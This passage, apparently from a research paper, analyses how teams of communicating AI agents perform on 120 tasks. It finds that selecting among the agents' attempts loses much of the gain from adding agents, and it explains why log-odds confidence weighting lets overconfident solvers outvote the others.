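A team of nine agents that could ask one another for information produced at least one successful result for 107 of the 120 tasks, but the system selected a successful result for only 75. Increasing the team from three agents to nine raised the best available score by 16 points but left the score of the selected results about the same, so most of the benefit of the extra agents was lost in selection.

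Communication had almost the opposite effect. Among teams of nine, it raised the number of tasks that at least one agent completed only from 106 to 107, but raised the number of successful selections from 67 to 75. This may be because communication helped more agents succeed at the same tasks, which made a poor selection method more likely to pick a successful attempt.

The selection method can also affect which way of sharing looks best. In the AppWorld test with the smaller model, the adapted version of *Learning to Share* scored slightly higher on the selected results, but *Ask on Demand* led by 38.1 to 35.3 percent on the best available results.

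In principle, a program could weight each attempt separately by using the solver's stated confidence as p in the log-odds formula. But agents are often overconfident, and the formula magnifies the effect. On a question with two options, a solver that states 95 percent confidence gets a weight of 2.94, enough to outvote seven solvers that each state 60 percent. Selecting only the most confident agent's answer makes the problem worse, because one overconfident agent can then decide the result however many others disagree.
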